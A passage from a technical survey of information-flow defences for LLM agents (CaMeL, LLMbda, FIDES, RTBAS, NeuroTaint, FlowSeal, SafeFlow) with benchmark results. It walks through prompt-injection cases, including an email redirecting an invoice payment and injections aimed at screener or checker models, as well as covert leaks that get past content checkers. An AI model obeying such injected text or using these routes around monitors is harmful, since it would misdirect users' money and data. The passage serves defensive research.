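A system that updates labels only on the lines it runs would keep these records:

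| After line | Balance above the threshold | Balance not above it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | `tmp` true, public; `rich` true, public | the same |
| 3 | `tmp` false, secret | `tmp` true, public |
| 4 | `rich` true, public | `rich` false, public |
| 5 | email sent | no email |

When the balance is high, line 3 changes `tmp` inside a secret branch, so `tmp` becomes secret. Line 4 then skips its assignment, and `rich` keeps its initial public label. When the balance is low, line 3 skips its assignment, so `tmp` stays public and line 4 sets `rich` to false without making it secret. Either way, `rich` ends up public, and its value gives the result of the secret test on line 3. Because `rich` is public, the test on line 5 looks harmless, and the email goes out.

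J. S. Fenton described this problem in 1974, and Dorothy Denning rewrote it as ordinary code two years later. Garby and colleagues found it in CaMeL's interpreter, which raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. A purely dynamic monitor misses the leak because it observes one run at a time. When the balance is high, the information about `rich` comes from an assignment that the program skipped, so the monitor has no event to label.

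A static checker can avoid the problem because it reads both branches, so it can raise the label of every variable that either branch might change, whichever branch runs.

Garby and colleagues' own system, LLMbda, is still dynamic but adds a rule called *no-high-upgrade*, which stops the program if a branch that depends on a secret would change something public. With a high balance, the five-line program would stop at line 3, before reaching the email.

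LLMbda applies this rule to the conversation with the model, which also changes as the program runs. In one example, a program tells the model that x is false. If a secret value is true, the program then tells the model to set x to true. Finally, it asks for x. The interpreter stops the program at the second message, because sending it would make a public conversation depend on the secret.

### The retry loop

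Stopping a program also leaks information. Anyone who notices that the five-line program failed can infer that the balance was high. Most information-flow systems accept this kind of leak because it usually amounts to about one bit per run.

The second leak in CaMeL comes from repeating such runs. CaMeL's interpreter sits inside a Python loop that asks the planner for another program when one fails, and the label tracking does not cover that loop. A secret can affect whether a policy blocks an attempt, and each new attempt starts with clean labels even though it depends on earlier outcomes. Garby and colleagues show that repeated attempts can then leak the whole secret one bit at a time. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes back to the planner, which reduces the leak but comes with no proof.

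They also found that CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into fixed text. The three faults show that an interpreter can be flawed even when the design behind it is sound. They are in the software, not in the idea of fixing a plan in advance, and the developers could presumably repair them.

Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, moves its retries to a practice phase. The planner writes a program and runs it on made-up data, with tools that cannot send money or change passwords. If the program fails, the planner sees the error, which cannot depend on a real email or balance, and tries again. The planner then writes a final version, which runs on the real data. But the practice phase does not reveal policy violations, so a program that breaks an information-flow rule fails only when it runs on the real data.

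### Fork and clear

FIDES and CaMeL both have a fixed division between a planner and a quarantined model. LLMbda instead is a small programming language in which a developer can build that division, or a different one. A program can send a message to a model and use the reply as data or as code. The language keeps a context label for the current conversation, and it has two commands for managing that conversation:

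- `fork` makes a temporary copy of the conversation, runs some code in the copy, and then restores the original. The code's result survives, with its label.
- `clear` empties the current conversation.

Together they make a quarantined query. In simplified form, the program for finding Acme's account number is:

```
account = fork(
    clear
    ask("Find the account number: " + email)
)
```

The model receives the email in an empty conversation, so it cannot reveal anything from the planner's history. Without `clear`, it would also read that history, and any secret there would make the answer secret. When the fork ends, the email disappears from the history and only the answer remains, still untrusted. Without `fork`, the email would stay in the main conversation and make every later reply untrusted.

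Sometimes `fork` alone is more useful. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, a program gives the model long instructions for extracting British postcodes and then forks the conversation once for each of three addresses. All three queries inherit the instructions, but none can influence the others.

With `fork`, a program can limit how far a label spreads, which the basic planner cannot do. A developer can still choose to put a stranger's email in the main conversation, but the interpreter then runs any code the model writes under an untrusted program-counter (pc) label, so that code cannot call tools that require trusted input.

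### Explicit secrecy

Proofs about these systems differ mainly in whether they cover implicit flows. Costa and colleagues chose a property for FIDES called *explicit secrecy*, which requires that if the agent performs a given series of actions, secret data must not affect what those actions write in public places. It does not cover implicit flows, which are what an observer could learn from the fact that the agent performed those actions instead of others.

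Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the stored data that agree on everything public, written d₁ =_L d₂. Let *g* be the combined effect that a run starting from d₁ has on the data. Explicit secrecy requires that for every such d₂,

g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

A tool that copies the balance into a public file breaks this condition, because the file would differ between d₁ and d₂. The two-line program at the start of this section satisfies it, because when the email goes out, *g* adds the word "hello" to the stranger's inbox whatever the balance is. The definition does not compare this run with one in which the agent sends nothing.

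Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property, *noninterference*, which covers both kinds of flow. They judged it too restrictive because, in their setting, it would roughly mean banning tools that can write to public places once any tool that can read secrets has run. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracked private data on Android phones, made the same compromise.

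The ban would most restrict an agent that chooses each call after reading the previous result, because once the agent has read a secret, every later call might depend on it. It would restrict a program written in advance less, because such a program can read a secret on one line and send a public message on the next, as long as the secret does not affect the message's content or whether the program sends it.

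### Noninterference with a random model

Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for every program in LLMbda, including programs that ask a model for code and run it. If two runs start with the same public data but different secrets, an observer of the public results should see the same outcomes with the same probabilities. The property has to use probabilities because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Costa and colleagues' definition assumes that a model always gives the same answer.

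The exception is that a secret may affect whether a run finishes, and a run stopped by a policy counts as not finishing. The property is therefore called *termination-insensitive* probabilistic noninterference (TIPNI).

Defining the exception precisely took some care. Let μ and ν give the probabilities of each public outcome under two different secrets. Each may add up to less than 1, with the rest being the chance that the run does not finish. The two are *compatible*, written μ ⌣ ν, if there is some ω for which

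μ ≤ ω, ν ≤ ω and Σω ≤ 1,

where ≤ must hold for every outcome. In other words, both could turn into the same set of probabilities if more runs finished.

For example, suppose the agent replies "yes" with probability 0.5 and "no" with probability 0.3 under one secret, and with probabilities 0.4 and 0.5 under another. The larger probability for each answer is 0.5, and these add up to 1, so the two sets of probabilities are compatible. If the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3 under one secret and 0.3 and 0.7 under the other, the larger ones would add up to 1.4, so no ω could cover both and the difference would be a leak. When every run finishes, compatible probabilities have to be identical.

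For a conversation C, a program with its data e, and an observer who may see everything up to label m, TIPNI requires that

C₀ ~ₘ C₁ and e₀ ~ₘ e₁ imply ⟦pc ⊢ C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦pc ⊢ C₁, e₁⟧ₘ.

The symbol ~ₘ means that the observer cannot tell the two sides apart, and the double brackets stand for the probabilities of the outcomes that the observer can see. The leak is measured as half the sum of the gaps between the two sets of probabilities. The property also ensures that this leak cannot exceed the average chance of not finishing. In the first example both figures are 0.15, so the leak is as large as the property allows. An agent that policies often stop mid-run could therefore leak more than one whose runs almost always finish.

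The proof uses a second, hypothetical way of running programs, which skips any computation that starts to depend on something the observer may not see and returns an empty value instead. Its outcomes cannot depend on the secret, because it never uses the secret. It also produces each visible outcome at least as often as the real version, because it finishes some runs that the real version doesn't. Its probabilities can therefore serve as ω.

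Garby and colleagues wrote the interpreter in Lean, a proof assistant, and used Lean to check the proofs. They also proved that the interpreter produces outcomes with the probabilities given by the formal definition. This result connects the theorems about the design to the software people run, a step that is usually missing.

| | Explicit secrecy in FIDES | TIPNI in LLMbda |
|---|---|---|
| Secret copied into public data | Covered | Covered |
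| Secret revealed by the choice of action | Not covered | Covered |
| Secret revealed by whether the run finishes | Not covered | Limited by the chance of not finishing |
| Programs covered | One agent loop, with any tools | Every program in the language |
| Assumption about the model | Same input, same output | Fixed probabilities for each conversation |

LLMbda's theorem, like the basic planner's labels, holds even if an attacker dictates every reply. But it assumes that a reply depends only on the current conversation, so it doesn't cover a hosted model that remembers earlier conversations.

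Other assumptions matter more in practice. Developers must label the data sources correctly and put checks on the tools. The theory also treats all tools and data as parts of the program, which Garby and colleagues name as a limitation because a real bank or mail server is outside it. Costa and colleagues explicitly exclude timing and the length of network packets. LLMbda's definition compares final results, so it does not cover timing either. The limit on leaks applies to a single run, so an outside program that restarted failed LLMbda runs could recreate the retry leak.

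### Endorsement that cannot release secrets

Endorsement and declassification let an agent do useful things that strict flow rules would block. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the examples of following outside documentation and releasing selected private information. But attackers can try to exploit each exception.

In LLMbda, a program relaxes integrity with an explicit command, `endorse`, so a reviewer can find every place where it happens. If *i* is the new integrity and *s* the value's existing confidentiality, the result gets the label

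pc ⊔ (i, s).

The command has no way to change *s*. Endorsing a secret password from an untrusted file produces a trusted password that is still secret.

A second theorem, *insulated* TIPNI, makes this separation precise. An observer who can see only public data learns no more about secrets than before, however often the program uses `endorse` and whatever an attacker puts in the untrusted data. With the two parts of the label swapped, the theorem also covers declassification, so a developer can relax confidentiality without weakening integrity. But it gives no guarantee for a program that relaxes both. The invoice request may need to do so, because the account number needs endorsement and the manager's summary needs declassification.

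The pc in the formula limits who can use the command. Suppose the program lets the email decide whether to trust the account number:

```
if email_says_genuine:
    account = endorse(account)
```

The test depends on the email, so pc is untrusted inside the branch. The join makes the result untrusted as well, so the endorsement has no effect. Endorsement also has no effect if an attacker persuades a model to write code containing `endorse`, because code from an untrusted conversation runs with an untrusted pc.

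An attacker can get around this only if the program has already endorsed the text from which the model writes the code. Garby and colleagues suggest an extra mark that stays on every endorsed value. In generated code, a modified `endorse` replaces the original and stops the program when it meets a marked value. They have not yet worked out exactly what this guarantees.

### Trusting the account number

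Randori's planner decides which values to endorse when it writes the program, before it reads any outside data. For the invoice, it could endorse whatever account number the email contains. Garby and colleagues see this endorsement as a record of the trust the user delegated by asking the agent to pay Acme's invoice, though the user did so without knowing the number. If the email contains the attacker's account number, the program endorses it and pays the attacker. Both attacks that succeeded against Randori worked this way. FIDES's limit on short answers does not help, because an account number is not one of a few fixed options.

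A better program would compare the number with a trusted supplier record. The order of the steps matters. If the program tests the untrusted number directly, pc becomes untrusted and the payment tool refuses the call even when the numbers match. Garby and colleagues met the same problem when checking a value against a fixed list. Their solution is to endorse a copy, test the copy, and let it out only if it passes. Applied to the invoice, this gives:

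```
known   = supplier_account("Acme")
checked = endorse(account)
if checked == known:
    send_money(recipient=known, amount=amount)
else:
    ask_user(account, known)
```

An attacker who changes the number in the email can delay the payment but cannot redirect it. The name "Acme" has to come from the user's request, since otherwise the attacker could choose any supplier on file. The supplier record also needs protection, because if the agent can update bank details from an email, the attacker can send a notice of a new account before sending the invoice. The check does not cover the amount, which needs its own limit or a match with a purchase order.

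The program must declassify the summary before sending it to the manager. Because the user named the manager, the program can do this by adding that one person to the summary's permitted readers. The quarantined model should read only Acme's email when it writes the summary, so that an injected instruction cannot make it copy other secrets.

### Asking the user

When the account is new or does not match, someone has to decide whether the payment should go ahead. Garby and colleagues call endorsement a programmable form of user confirmation, but the planner endorses the account number in advance, without having seen it, while a user who confirms the payment can look at the actual number.

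That helps only if the prompt contains something to compare it with. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. A user can't tell from "Pay $4,800 to account 20417733" whose account it is. A useful prompt would also show that the number came from today's email and that last month's payment went to a different account. The paper also cites work by Wang showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent carries out. To prevent this, the program should endorse the exact number on the screen and refuse to pay if the number later changes.

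The main objection to confirmation, which Willison raised in 2023, is that people stop reading the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' use of file systems and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 cases the problem was automatic approval, including a "YOLO mode" that some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything. These figures describe reported problems, so they do not measure how often users approve something harmful.

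Better wording alone will not solve this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in released products show only a raw command on one line. It also describes a trade-off between tiring the user with prompts and letting the agent do more without asking. Approving a whole plan at once reduces the number of prompts, but a plan to "pay the account in Acme's email" looks the same whether the email is real or fake. The paper identifies one approach, asking only about risky actions, that is said to offer both few prompts and strong security, but finds no released product that uses it.

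*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests monitoring the reviewer as well, for example by tracking whether approval rates change as the reviewer tires. It also suggests tracking whether the reviewer still asks for more information when the stakes rise, since a reviewer who no longer does is probably not checking what they approve.

A supplier check would reduce the number of prompts more directly. Someone who pays the same companies every month would rarely see one, and a prompt would usually mean that an account number had changed.

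## Estimating which inputs influenced a model's output

Some approval prompts appear only because the model read an untrusted document that did not affect what it did. Ordinary code cannot detect this, because a model's output does not reliably show which inputs it used.

The designs described so far avoid estimating which inputs influenced a model's output, but other researchers attempt it. One approach is to run the model again on fewer inputs. Another is to ask a model to judge which inputs were relevant or whether an output reveals protected content.

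### Running the model again without some inputs

Suppose an agent has read an untrusted email from Acme and the company's trusted supplier register, and then asks a model for Acme's account number. Under the context label, the answer is untrusted, even if the model took the number from the register.

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, check whether the model could have given the same answer without the email:

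1. The model answers from everything it has read.
2. The program picks a label L′ that is milder than the context label and keeps only the documents at or below it.
3. It measures how well the model, given only those documents, predicts the original answer.
4. If the prediction is nearly as good, the program tries still milder labels. If not, it abandons L′ and everything milder.
5. The model writes a new answer using only the documents that the chosen label allows, and the new answer gets that label.

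The test in step 3 is

U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C|L′) ≤ λ.

Here x is the question, y the original answer, C the full set of documents, and C|L′ the documents with labels at or below L′. U measures how well the model predicts y, and λ is the largest drop in U the developer will accept. The paper uses negative *perplexity* for U. Perplexity is 1 when the model assigns probability 1 to every token in the answer, and rises as the answer becomes less probable.

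If the email and the register agree, the register alone predicts the answer well, so the program drops the email and marks the new answer as trusted. If the email contains an attacker's number and the model returns it, that answer is very unlikely given the register alone, so the test fails, the answer stays untrusted, and a strict payment policy blocks it.

Testing every combination of n documents would take 2ⁿ runs. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid this by testing labels instead of documents. With only two labels, "trusted" and "untrusted", the program needs one extra scoring pass and one new answer, however many documents there are. The search can miss a milder label because it assumes that extra documents never make the model's predictions worse, and sometimes they do.

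Step 5 is important because the perplexity test can miss a document's influence on a single token. Suppose a 100-token summary contains one digit that came from the attacker's email. With all the documents, the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, so the perplexity is about 1.11. Without the email, the probability of that digit falls to 0.001, but the perplexity rises only to about 1.19 because it averages over all 100 tokens. A λ of 0.1 would accept this increase. If the program then kept the original summary, the attacker's digit would be labelled trusted. A new summary written without the email cannot contain anything from it, so its label does not depend on the accuracy of the estimate.

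The *choice* of label can still reveal information, because the program chooses L′ by looking at all the documents, including the ones it then drops. If an answer is labelled public, an observer learns that the secret documents made little difference to it. This is an implicit flow, though a small one when there are few possible labels.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on invented personal records, news articles and agent conversations. It found the exact label in at least 75% of cases and improved on the context label in at least half. In more than 85% of the agent conversation cases, it gave a less restrictive label than a baseline that asked the model to predict the label.

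### Hiding inputs before the agent acts

The method above labels a single answer. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, apply the same principle to every step an agent takes, and decide what the model may see before it produces the final version of that step:

1. A *screener* identifies the parts of the history that matter for the next action.
2. The program joins the labels of those parts into one label ℓ.
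3. It blanks out every part of the history whose label is not at or below ℓ.
4. The model chooses its tool calls from what remains.
5. Code checks ℓ against the policy for each tool and asks the user about any call that fails.
6. The tool's result gets the join of ℓ and the label of the data it returned.

In the invoice example, suppose the user typed the account number and the amount, and the agent then opened Acme's email. RTBAS can classify the email as irrelevant, hide it and still make the payment under a trusted label. If the account number is only in the email, the email is relevant, and RTBAS has to prompt the user. All the calls the model makes in one step share the label ℓ, so RTBAS, unlike FIDES, cannot label a recipient as trusted and the message text as untrusted.

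Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. The first is another language model, which reads the history with each part numbered and lists the parts it classifies as relevant. The second uses *attention scores*, which estimate how much less predictable the output would become if a given input token were missing. The agent first writes a draft. A small open model computes the scores for the draft, and a neural network trained on 40 labelled test cases uses them to classify each part of the history as relevant or not. The agent then writes its real output from the redacted history.

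Neither screener is reliable enough to assign labels by itself. The neural network was right 81% of the time on test data. In a case study of calls made by Claude, 44% of the scores for inputs that a call depended on were below 0.2, as were most of the scores for irrelevant inputs.

Redaction lets RTBAS tolerate these errors. If the screener wrongly dismisses the email, the program hides it from the model. The agent may then fail at the task, but no text from the email can reach the tool call. If the screener wrongly includes the email, the user gets an unnecessary prompt. On this basis, Zhong and colleagues say that screener mistakes cannot compromise security.

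That claim is a little too strong, because the screener itself reads untrusted text. An attacker could send an email that instructs the language-model screener to treat it as irrelevant. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a typed account number unless the inbox shows that the bill has already been settled. If the screener hides the inbox, the agent finds no notice and pays a second time, under a trusted label. The damage is limited because step 3 keeps *everything* at or below ℓ, so an attacker who controls the screener can only choose a label, not an arbitrary selection of messages. With two levels each of integrity and confidentiality, the attacker has at most four versions of the history to choose from. AgentDojo's attacks target the agent, so Zhong and colleagues' results do not cover attacks on the screener.

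On the 629 cases in AgentDojo's first version, RTBAS with GPT-4o stopped every attack that broke the policy. In one Workspace case, a possible injection was in text the user had written, so it had a trusted label and RTBAS did not track it. Without attacks, utility fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. Slack was by far the worst suite, with 22% and 33% of tasks completed, respectively. Many Slack tasks ask the agent to read a web page and act on it, so the untrusted page does influence the agent's actions, and a better estimate of influence would not help. The experiment skipped suspicious calls instead of asking a user, who might have approved some of them.

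Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks involving private data such as card numbers and past orders. A system that asked before every tool call asked unnecessarily in 11 of them. RTBAS with the language-model screener asked unnecessarily in 3 and failed to ask when it should have in 4. (The paper appears to swap the definitions of its two error rates, but its discussion makes the meaning clear.) Screening roughly doubled the cost and running time on banking tasks. Zhong and colleagues say the earlier method needs 16 to 64 extra model calls when there are four to six levels of label. This seems high if the levels run in a single order, because the search then needs at most one test per level.

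### Tracing influence after a run

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and colleagues, April 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which estimates influence from the log of a finished run, without hiding inputs or regenerating outputs. It is meant to help an investigator determine which source affected which sink, and how.

NeuroTaint builds a graph in which each node is a tool call, with its arguments, its session and the sources that may have affected it. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint saves the source labels with it and restores them when the agent reads the item back, even days later. NeuroTaint reports a flow from a labelled source only if a later call to a sink also passes one of NeuroTaint's tests.

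Four of the tests check whether the source's content appears in the sink's arguments. NeuroTaint appends a unique marker to each source and checks whether it reappears. It then looks for overlapping wording, using a low threshold of 15% because arguments are often short. To catch paraphrases, it converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how similar the lists are. It repeats that comparison on small pieces of the source, because one malicious paragraph may barely change the numbers for a long web page. Since the marker is at the end of the source, a summary that cuts off the end of a document would probably remove it, contrary to the paper's claim that the marker survives such summaries.

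If none of these tests finds a match, NeuroTaint checks whether the source influenced the agent's decision. It replaces the source with neutral text such as "No relevant information found" and prompts a language model to predict whether the agent would still have made the call. This prediction is weaker evidence than running the agent again, and the confidence score is also the model's own estimate.

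NeuroTaint removes one source at a time, so it can miss the influence of duplicated instructions. Suppose an attacker puts the same instruction on two web pages and the agent reads both. If either page were removed, the agent would still follow the instruction on the other, so even with correct predictions, NeuroTaint would identify neither page as an influence. Siddiqui and colleagues' method avoids this problem by removing all the untrusted documents together.

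The paper tests NeuroTaint on its own benchmark, TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, information from the source reaches the sink or affects the decision to use it. NeuroTaint's *precision*, the share of its alerts that were correct, was 0.921. Its *recall*, the share of real flows that it found, was 0.935. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline the paper calls FIDES. The real flows break down as follows:

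| Main evidence of the flow | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Exact marker | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Overlapping wording | 45 of 45 | 36 of 45 |
| Similar meaning | 75 of 85 | 40 of 85 |
| Match with part of a long source | 15 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Effect on the decision | 37 of 40 | 17 of 40 |

NeuroTaint raised only 16 false alarms, but it raised one in each of the 14 scenarios where the output covered the same topic as an untrusted source without drawing on it. Real agents often read several documents about one subject, so false alarms could be much more common in use. The paper also mentions a stricter similarity threshold, 0.95 instead of 0.60, for "safe-control policies". If this refers to the harmless scenarios, NeuroTaint had an advantage in them that it would not have in practice, because nobody knows in advance which runs are harmless.

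### The FIDES baseline in TaintBench

The comparison is weak evidence about FIDES as Costa and colleagues designed it. The baseline mainly looks for a path from a listed source to a listed sink and treats it as strong evidence of a flow. According to the paper, such a system misses cases where a poisoned search result makes the agent choose a different tool. But FIDES itself either hides the search result from the planner or treats the next tool choice as untrusted, so it does not need to determine whether the result changed the decision.

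The baseline's recall is also suspiciously low for a method that is supposed to be over-cautious. It raised no alerts in four of the 20 frameworks, including both browser agents, which suggests that it failed to recognise their tools. Without those four, its F1 score rises to about 0.58. A program that raised an alert in every TaintBench scenario would score 0.67, with perfect recall and 50% precision.

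NeuroTaint and the baseline performed almost identically on two older benchmarks. Their F1 scores were 0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent, and both scored 0.760 on a subset of ToolEmu, which simulates risky tool use. These benchmarks measure whether an agent did something unsafe rather than where the information came from.

FIDES checks a tool call before it runs, while NeuroTaint examines it afterwards, so it cannot stop a payment. NeuroTaint's audit adds only about a quarter of a second per run, which makes it practical for investigating failures or finding policies that need tightening.

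### Asking a model whether an output reveals a secret

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's judgement to decide whether private information may leave. It starts with attacks that contain no injected instructions. In one, Jane's agent knows Mark's medical history. Mark's ex-wife Emily shares a page that mixes true and false statements about his health and asks the agent to delete any that do not match its records. The agent writes nothing confidential, but its deletions show Emily which statements are true.

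This attack and two others leaked 44% to 76% of the private items from an agent instructed to get consent before answering a request for information. The agent did not recognise these tasks as requests for information, so it never tried to get consent.

Their defence, FlowSeal, moves that decision out of the agent. Each private record has an owner and a list of people who may receive it. Code intercepts every tool call, tracks which records the agent has read, and checks the destination of anything the agent writes or shares. If the code cannot determine whether the recipient is authorised, it sends the relevant records and the proposed output to a separate model. This *content checker* is not given the agent's conversation and returns only "safe" or "blocked".

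The checker in effect declassifies data automatically. It lets an agent that has read Mark's records send Emily an unrelated message, which a strict context label would block. In the tests, FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% of private items and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences.

Shim and colleagues also prove that no private record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers "safe". The guarantee therefore depends mostly on how often the checker makes this mistake, which the proof does not address. Emily cannot talk to the checker, but she can influence the text it reads. She might tell the agent which fruit stands for which diagnosis, then ask it to reply with the name of a fruit. The checker would see Mark's records and the word "plum", but not the conversation that explains the code. Keeping Emily's messages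 from the checker prevents her from persuading it, but also removes the evidence it would need to detect the code.

The paper claims that FIDES leaves all policy enforcement to the language model and is therefore open to the same attacks. This does not match Costa and colleagues' algorithm, in which the model proposes calls and may inspect hidden values, but code tracks the labels and checks the policy. If the agent tried to write Mark's diagnosis on Emily's page, the confidentiality rule would block the write because Emily is not a permitted reader, whether or not the model recognised the request as a trick.

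A FIDES deployment could still fail if its policy or labels were wrong. The AgentDojo policy allows a message if either the context is trusted or the readers are authorised, so it could release the diagnosis if the system treated Emily's request as trusted. The deletion attack would also work if the developer had not listed deletion from a shared page as a way of sending information out. Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES, partly because it was hard to fit into their benchmark.

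### When attackers target the estimate

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying et al., 2026) gives a model a larger role and measures what happens when attackers target that model. The system protects groups of agents that divide up a task. One agent might read a password file, another rewrite its contents and a third email the result, though no single step looks clearly harmful.

In SafeFlow, a model labels the original request with risks such as "credential access" or "external send", and code copies the labels along every message and handover between agents. The model then reconstructs what each step did from the messages and tool records. SafeFlow holds back irreversible actions until fixed rules have checked the whole chain. The rules always give the same result for the same records, but the model produces some of those records, so a missed label or a missing link in the chain can let a harmful action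 through.

On four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. The agents completed about 91% of harmless tasks with SafeFlow and 95% without it. When Dai and colleagues disguised the sensitive data, split the task across more agents or obscured the tools and their targets, the average attack success rate rose to 22.7%. In a separate test, they planted text to mislead SafeFlow's own model. The most effective version, a false claim that the action had been authorised, raised the attack success rate from 12.7% to 15.4%. The increase is small, but the test used only three fixed kinds of injection, and an attacker who could keep trying new wording might do better.

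Estimation lets an agent act after reading an irrelevant email or send a harmless message after reading a secret, both of which a context label may forbid. However, it adds a component that attackers can try to manipulate. In RTBAS and Siddiqui and colleagues' method, a manipulated estimate changes what the model reads, but the label on its output still covers everything it read. In FlowSeal and SafeFlow, a manipulated model can leak the secret, so an irreversible action, such as a bank transfer, needs a check that does not rely on the model's judgment.

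## Coarse and fine tracking compared on security and completed tasks

Finer labels are worth the extra machinery only if agents complete more tasks with them and stay as secure as with coarse labels. The cleanest test is in the FIDES paper, where Costa and colleagues ran three planners on the same AgentDojo tasks with the same model and policies: a basic planner with a single label for the whole context, FIDES, and a variable-passing planner that cannot read the values it hides. Each planner ran with the policy checks on and off. The results are averages over five runs, and most are for GPT-4o.

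### Successful attacks on each planner

| Planner | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 |
| Variable passing | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

With the policies on, coarse labels were as secure as fine ones. With them off, FIDES let 21 attacks through because nothing stopped the planner from inspecting an untrusted email and then obeying it. That is about as many as the 20 that got past AgentDojo's own tool filter, which removes the tools a task doesn't need. The variable passing planner needed no policies because it never reads untrusted text. (The paper says that almost all attacks succeeded against the unprotected basic planner, but 152 is at most a quarter of the benchmark's pairings.)

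These counts leave out attacks that Costa and colleagues rejected as successes after checking by hand. With the policies on, AgentDojo's scorer counted 18 successful attacks against the basic planner, 14 against variable passing and 3 against FIDES. (The paper gives 20 for the basic planner, but its figures for the four suites add up to 18.) Some of these supposed successes were calls that a policy had blocked, such as an attempt to invite an outsider to Slack.

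Others were actions that the policies allow, such as creating a calendar event with no participants, or posting a Slack message without a link or information its readers aren't allowed to see. Excluding these from the successful attacks is harder to justify, because a stranger who can post a false message in a company's Slack channel through an employee's agent has achieved something. The zeros mean only that no attack broke the policies, and some attacks may still have had an effect.

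Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targets it. This sets a clear baseline, but it gives the labels an advantage they would lack in real use, because a developer labelling a company's data doesn't know in advance which fields will be attacked.

### Tasks completed with GPT-4o

Without an attack, the two main planners completed these percentages of tasks:

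| Planner | Policies | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| FIDES | off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| Basic | on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES | on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

With the policies on, FIDES leads by an average of 8 percentage points when each suite counts equally. The lead rises to 11 points when each task counts equally, because Workspace has 40 of the 97 tasks.

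The basic planner loses 42 points when the policies are applied, while FIDES loses only 11. But FIDES has already lost 24 points before any policy applies, because GPT-4o handles variables badly. It confused their names and did not consistently query the quarantined model, even on tasks where it was able to. These mistakes offset most of FIDES's advantage under the policies.

In Travel, the basic planner beat FIDES by 32 points. These tasks leak no confidential data, so the policies rarely block the planner, and it can read the hotel reviews and continue. Its score rose by 3 points when the policy checks were turned on, which is probably noise. FIDES hides the same reviews, so the model has to work through variables without gaining any permissions.

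One of the paper's worked examples shows how much work this adds. The user wants to book a Paris hotel if its rating is above 4. The basic planner could fetch the reviews and make the booking. FIDES fetches the reviews, asks the quarantined model three questions, inspects one of the answers and then books. Each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. (With the policies on, the booking would fail under either planner, because reserving a hotel requires a trusted context.)

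The variable passing planner averaged 46% with the policies on, only 4 points behind FIDES, but some of its successes were lucky guesses. By Costa and colleagues' classification, it should not be able to complete any Travel task, since all of them depend on hidden text, yet it completed 44% of them. In some cases it recommended the right hotel without seeing any ratings. In a banking task about the price of a New Year's gift, it picked the only payment dated 1 January. AgentDojo also gives credit on some tasks when the agent correctly does nothing. FIDES's scores may include lucky guesses as well.

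### Results with o1

The FIDES paper's introduction says that hiding and revealing data lowers utility by "only 6.3%", which does not match the 24 points in the table above. The 6.3 comes from a second set of tests, also published in 2025, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and the policies off. It is a difference in percentage points:

| Planner | Policies | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
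|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | off | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| FIDES | off | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| Basic | on | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| FIDES | on | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

With o1, FIDES's lead under the policies doubles to 16 points, and its deficit in Travel shrinks from 32 points to 7. The basic planner barely improves, because even a better model cannot remove a label from the conversation.

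The policies now lower FIDES's task completion by 17 points, up from 11. This is probably because o1 is better at tasks where the planner has to inspect untrusted data, and the policies then block the next step. Costa and colleagues estimate that a perfect model would complete every data-independent task under these policies, which make up 95% of tasks in Workspace, 90% in Travel, 56% in Banking and 57% in Slack. In Banking and Slack, o1 is already at or near this level. Current models are much stronger than o1 and could probably close some of the gap in Workspace and Travel, but many of the remaining Banking and Slack tasks are data-dependent.

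The variable passing planner, by contrast, did worse with o1 than with GPT-4o. Its average with the policies on fell from 46% to 20%, and in Travel it completed 4% of tasks. According to the paper's text, this planner performs well with o1, but the tables show the opposite. The planner's standing instructions tell the model to stop if it needs to see hidden data. o1 probably scored lower because it followed this instruction where GPT-4o had guessed.

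### FIDES's policies in other systems

The choice of policy can affect task completion more than the choice of planner. Palumbo and colleagues implemented two policies in one enforcement system, the label policy from FIDES and their own policy based on the recorded provenance of the data, and ran both on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Both kept attack success below 1%, but the agent completed 33.2% of tasks under the FIDES policy and 62.5% under the provenance policy. This 29-point difference is larger than the 8-point difference between the basic planner and FIDES.

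The 33.2% is not a fair score for FIDES as a whole, because the test used AgentDojo's built-in agent, which lacks FIDES's method of hiding values from the planner. The score is closer to the basic planner's 41.9%.

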